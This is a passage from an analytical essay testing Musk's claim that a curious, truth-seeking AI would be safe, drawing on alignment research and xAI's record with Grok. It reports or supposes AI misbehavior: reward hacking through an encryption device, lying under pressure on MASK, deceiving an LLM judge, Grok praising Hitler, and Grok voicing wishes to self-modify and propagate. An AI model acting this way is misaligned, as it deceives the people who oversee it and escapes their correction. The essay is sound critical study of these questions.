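A coin toss illustrates the difference. If both agents already know that the coin is fair, the entropy-seeking agent earns one bit for every toss and could keep tossing it forever. The information-seeking agent earns nothing, because it learns nothing new about how the world works. If it instead thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, it earns one bit from the first toss, which reveals which kind of coin it is, and nothing from later tosses.

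Alexander worried that an AI with an information-theoretic idea of curiosity might replace humans with random noise, because noise is more complex than humans. He admitted that this was exaggerated, but it is about right for the entropy-seeking agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that noise distracts such an agent from learning about its environment. The information-seeking agent is not distracted by noise, but it values every bit of information equally. It would therefore place great value on learning the exact position of each grain of sand in the Sahara, which hardly anyone would want to know.

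Both agents only explore, and their definitions have no term for the damage that exploring might do. The definitions do include a time limit. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the agent counts what it learns up to the end of a finite lifetime. The length of that lifetime could matter a great deal to people, because an agent with a million years left might wait to see what humanity does next, while one with a week would have more reason to take people apart.

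Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, has a definition closer to what scientists do. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he explained that data interests an observer with limited computing power while the observer is learning to describe it more briefly. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, replaced long tables of planetary positions with a short formula. Random noise is never interesting, because nobody can compress it. Other data is only "temporarily interesting", in his words, and becomes dull once the observer has found the pattern.

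At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the goal to give an AI, since it would motivate both science and art. According to the account in MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky stood up afterwards and told him that the AI would maximize it by building a device that encrypts a long string of 1s with a secret key and shows the AI the result. The encrypted string looks random, so the AI can't compress it. Then the device reveals the key, and the AI can compress the whole string to a single repeated digit. The AI has made enormous compression progress, and can do it again with a new key.

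The trick seems to satisfy Schmidhuber's definition, because the string has a simple pattern that the AI couldn't find before. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would have worked out the key itself, but Schmidhuber's theory is about limited observers, and any real AI will be one. Amending the definition could rule out encryption devices, but Yudkowsky argues in the talk that the AI searches more options than its designers can, so the next loophole will probably be one they haven't thought of. He had argued more generally in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that no simple design would be enough and that an AI should learn human values in detail.

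Musk could reply that he means human curiosity, which no formula captures. People do find each other more interesting than sand. But they are also curious about wars and murders, and most of them wouldn't start a war just to watch it, because they care about other things too.

### Chimpanzees and living civilizations

When Patel remarked that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees to expand, Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set aside protected areas for them. His example shows that a more intelligent species needn't wipe out a less intelligent one. But people protect chimpanzees largely because they feel sorry for them or think it wrong to let them die out, and the AI in Musk's argument needn't have either motive. Curiosity has also led people to harm chimpanzees. For decades, researchers infected them with hepatitis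 to study the disease. Even with protection, chimpanzees are endangered, mostly because humans wanted their forests for other uses.

A better defense is that a living civilization may teach an AI things that it can't learn any other way. Simulating the next thousand years of history accurately in every detail might take more resources than letting them happen. Humans also have an advantage over Alexander's lizard-people, because they already exist and have a real past to study. And because extinction is permanent, an AI that doesn't yet know what it will want to find out has a good reason not to destroy something so complicated. Musk told Patel that if humanity were gone, the AI would lose the information associated with it and could no longer see how people might evolve.

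Curiosity about people could well lead the AI to save some of them. But it is a reason to keep only as many as the AI's research needs, in whatever condition suits the research. A few thousand might do as well as eight billion. This reason would also weaken as the AI learned more about people. If the AI cared mainly about general principles, rough simulations might be enough from the start.

Musk doesn't seem to rely on curiosity alone either. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, "that's your daddy", and tell it not to forget to expand human consciousness. Zvi called this "profoundly unserious", and a curious AI wouldn't need the reminder if Musk's argument were sound. A curious AI that also cared about people would be much safer. Alexander, too, thought that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI as long as it wasn't the whole plan. But then people would be safe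 because the AI cared about them, and Musk had chosen curiosity so that nobody would have to program morality into it.

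## Whether xAI can train an AI to want the truth

Even if curiosity were a safe goal, xAI would still have to get an AI to have it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it can, writing in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that "nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into AI." The objection would apply equally to other companies and other goals, such as making an AI kind.

### From rewarded behavior to goals

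Scott Alexander recalled in Astral Codex Ten that around 2010, people who worried about AI debated which long-term goal to give it and hoped a programmer could simply write that goal into a file. Today's AIs have no such file. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets an enormous network of numbers act, scores what it does, and adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This can produce very reliable behavior without anyone knowing what goal, if any, lies behind it.

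Alexander imagined Musk rewarding an AI when it acts curious and punishing it when it doesn't. After many rounds, the AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune, and passes every curiosity test. It may now want what Musk wants, or it may want certainty about every atom in the solar system, with extra weight for the things people find interesting. That second goal would also lead it to explore Guatemala and Neptune, until it became powerful enough to get that certainty by emptying the solar system. Or the AI may be curious only about things that already exist. It would pass the same tests, but might later forbid people to have children because they would complicate its picture of the world.

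More tests of the same kind don't help. Suppose a developer initially thinks an AI is equally likely to want understanding and to want certainty about atoms. If both goals predict the same behavior on every test, the developer should still think them equally likely after a million passed tests. The developer could distinguish the goals only in a situation where they call for different actions. The clearest example is one in which the AI could dismantle the solar system.

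This shows that good behavior can't identify the goal, but not that the goal will be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it will be wrong by comparing training with evolution. The tastes that led our ancestors to eat healthy meals on the savannah lead people to eat Oreos now that someone can make them. Developers, unlike evolution, can notice an unwanted taste and train against it. But they first have to think of what might tempt the AI, and a superintelligence will have options that nobody has thought of.

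Alexander expected curiosity to be harder to get right than obedience, because companies can sell AIs trained to follow orders and find their mistakes along the way, whereas he couldn't see how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. xAI has avoided this problem by building an AI for office work. When it released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, Musk still called the model "maximally truth-seeking", but the company pitched it mainly as a tool for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). For the next version, reinforcement learning covered knowledge work, general coding, web development, computer-aided design and the optimization of low-level code, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). Training on these tasks doesn't reward an AI for wanting to understand the universe.

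### Saying, believing and wanting

An AI can say true things, hold accurate beliefs or want knowledge, and any of these can occur without the others. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests part of this distinction. It counts a model as accurate when its beliefs match the facts, and as lying when its answer differs from its belief. The test questions the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, asks about the same matter without that pressure, and compares the answers. More capable models held more accurate beliefs but weren't necessarily more honest. Under pressure, the models lied between 20% and 60% of the time. Telling them to always be honest improved honesty by about 12%, but they still lied in many cases.

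The test doesn't measure whether a model wants to know anything. Wanting knowledge also doesn't make anyone honest, since a spy may want it badly and lie to get it. A superintelligence that wants above all to understand the universe would have a reason to deceive anyone who might interrupt its research, so training it to want the truth wouldn't guarantee that it was honest.

xAI has published one observation that seems to bear on what Grok wants. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reports asking Grok what it would do without any duties or constraints. Grok expressed desires to modify itself and increase its own intelligence, to propagate itself, and to explore the universe. Musk would presumably like the part about the universe, and Yudkowsky would point to the rest. But a chatbot that has read a great deal of science fiction, and that comes from a company whose slogan is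 to understand the universe, might well say this whether or not it wants anything.

### Musk's case against programmed morality

Alexander sympathized with Musk's worry about whose morality an AI would get. He agreed that it felt creepy to give an AI one group's values, and worried that doing so could end moral progress by making the 2023 opinions of San Francisco professionals permanent. He hoped AIs could eventually reason about morality better than humans do, but thought developers should start by getting them to follow orders.

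Musk's other worry was the Waluigi effect, by which training an AI to be good could bring out the opposite behavior. Alexander thought in 2023 that there was little evidence for it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism, and when Alexander got it into the habit of praising historical figures and then asked it to praise Hitler, it refused. He had never seen the training backfire and make ChatGPT praise Hitler on its own. If the effect is real, it threatens Musk's plan as much as OpenAI's. Alexander argued that a curious AI ought to have an evil twin too, one that prefers boring moon dust to interesting humans and so sterilizes the Earth.

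Experiments in 2025 suggested that Alexander's dismissal was too quick. Jan Betley and colleagues gave chatbots extra training on examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. Although the examples contained nothing about ethics or politics, the chatbots afterwards sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or said that AIs should enslave humans. The training didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the effect apparently came from the bad intent that the original examples implied.

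Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but worse on some questions than others. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which answers would go wrong, which suggests that the training draws on tendencies the model already has.

These experiments show that a little training can turn a chatbot into something like a villain, as Musk feared. But they trained the chatbot to be bad, whereas Musk had claimed that teaching an AI to be good brings out the bad. The experiments are a better argument against careless or malicious training examples than against moral ones.

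Musk also cites HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its crew. In his reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith and to keep them from learning about it, and concluded that it should deliver them dead. He draws the lesson that nobody should make an AI lie. This is sensible, because people can't supervise an AI that is hiding things from them. But HAL also satisfied its orders in a way its makers hadn't imagined, and Yudkowsky expects any powerful AI to do the same. Even without orders to lie, HAL might still kill the crew if they got in the way of its main goal.

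### What happened to Grok

In May 2025 Grok told users on X that it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Grok account blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions. xAI had just given the same explanation for why Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects.

A worse episode followed in July. Over the holiday weekend, xAI used Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message) to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction on July 8, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). By then Grok had praised Hitler, posted antisemitic accusations and called itself "MechaHitler".

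xAI apologized and blamed an update that was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", in words quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had brought back old instructions, which led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X even when they were extremist, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* explained.

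Yudkowsky and Soares claimed too much when they wrote that Musk's plan had misfired "for the most basic reason we said that it would". If xAI's account is right, its staff gave a chatbot bad instructions and the chatbot followed them, which is mostly evidence of carelessness. The episode does show that Grok had no commitment to truth strong enough to survive a bad prompt, since it ignored the part of its instructions that called for well-substantiated claims. But one day of a chatbot being misled by its instructions is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

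When asked "What do you think?", Grok 4, released the same week, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025) quoted xAI's explanation: the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. When asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. Apparently nobody had asked for the habit of consulting Musk, so it is a small, harmless example of training producing something the model's makers didn't intend. xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", which leaves open what the training had taught the model.

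Musk's diagnosis differed from his company's. He complained that Grok was "too eager to please and be manipulated". He said he had adjusted the system prompt without success and thought the problem was in the foundation model, the large neural network Grok is built on. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a July 13 post in which he blamed the internet, which he said had a vast amount of left-wing nonsense, much less right-wing nonsense and not much in the middle. His solution was to retrain Grok on cleaned-up data.

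Better data could well make Grok's beliefs more accurate, but it wouldn't obviously change what Grok wants, and Musk's safety argument depends on what Grok wants. Somebody would also have to decide which text is nonsense, and choosing whose facts to keep raises the same problem as Musk's question about whose morality to program.

### Grok's scores for honesty

xAI uses MASK to measure how often Grok lies under pressure. The published rates look like a great improvement, but xAI changed the test along the way.

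| Model | Dishonest answers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | 46% to 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK with new grading |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK with new grading |

The new grading no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is reasonable, since playing a role isn't lying, but it means the last two scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Even the fall to 27% is uncertain, because xAI compared it with the same 43% it had reported for Grok 4 on the original test. The company suggested that Grok 4.20 was more honest "possibly due to improved instruction-following", and did not attribute the improvement to a greater desire for truth.

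xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training for honesty reduced lying. That may be true compared with the same model before that training, but Grok 4.1 still lied more often than Grok 4. For Grok 4.20, xAI had another language model judge how bad an undesirable behavior was and lowered the reward accordingly. This method has the weakness Alexander described, because a model that lies only when the judge won't notice earns the same reward as one that stops lying.

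Grok also still adapts its responses to what users believe. xAI gave Grok 4.20 pairs of conversations that differed only in the user's beliefs, such as whether aliens are real. Its responses differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4. When users suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, however, Grok 4.20 changed its answer only 4% of the time.

### xAI's safety framework and staff

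xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan, 2025). In August 2025 the company published a risk management framework under which it would accept a model for release if the model lied less than half the time on the MASK benchmark (xAI, 2025). AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called this "crazy" as a standard for the risk of losing control of an AI. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had failed to meet that standard. xAI said the score wasn't a serious concern because it expected people to use the model for programming, not as a general assistant.

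In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) gives its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its measures include oversight, training against deception and tests in closed environments. The 2025 version also said that xAI trains its models to obey a hierarchy of instructions. This approach is close to what Alexander recommended in place of Musk's plan, and it doesn't involve curiosity. It also fits poorly with Musk's view that nobody should expect to control a superintelligence for long.

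It is less clear who does this work at xAI. *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, former employees told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. One said that xAI had let its safety team go. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported that an engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company in June, alleging that it fired him in September 2025 shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. The former employees' accounts are anonymous and Kim's is an allegation, but they agree with one another.

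Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and said that Tesla and SpaceX make safe products without a large separate safety department, according to the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. But xAI's own 2025 framework said that advanced AI poses challenges not found in standard risk management in fields such as aerospace. Musk's approach may suit a car company, whose engineers know what a crash is and can stage as many as they need. Most of the complaints about Grok concern what it will say or draw for users. Preventing that is ordinary product safety, and a company could do it well without anyone working on how to give an AI a chosen goal.

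### Could a chatbot prove Yudkowsky wrong?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2025 that Yudkowsky's theory is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares give grounds for this criticism when they write that how a company trains a young AI has "little bearing on what it will pursue" as a superintelligence. If that is true, years of good behavior from Grok would prove nothing about how a superintelligence would behave, and since the MechaHitler episode also proves very little, Yudkowsky and Soares shouldn't present it as confirmation of their theory.

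A theory about a situation that hasn't arisen yet can still be true. Engineers have a well-tested theory of steel, so they can predict that a bridge will fall under a load it has never carried. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AIs acquire goals, which is a good reason to be less confident than Yudkowsky that the outcome would be fatal. But this doesn't help Musk much, since he can't test his prediction in advance either and he is the one proposing to build the AI.

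Yudkowsky sometimes treats present-day results as evidence. When the insecure-code experiments came out, he posted that he hadn't predicted the results and that they were possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because they suggested that training ties good traits together. If so, teaching an AI some of these traits might also teach it the others.

One part of the theory can be tested on today's models: whether trained behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. The results so far are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate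 audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Training can therefore generalize beyond its examples, which counts against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's pessimism. But nobody can yet rely on it to do so, even in models that people can still inspect and correct. The findings are also awkward for Musk, who chose truth-seeking to avoid teaching an AI morality. Besides the ethical advice, Anthropic had some success with documents about the values it wants Claude to have and with stories about AIs behaving well, and all of these teach morality.
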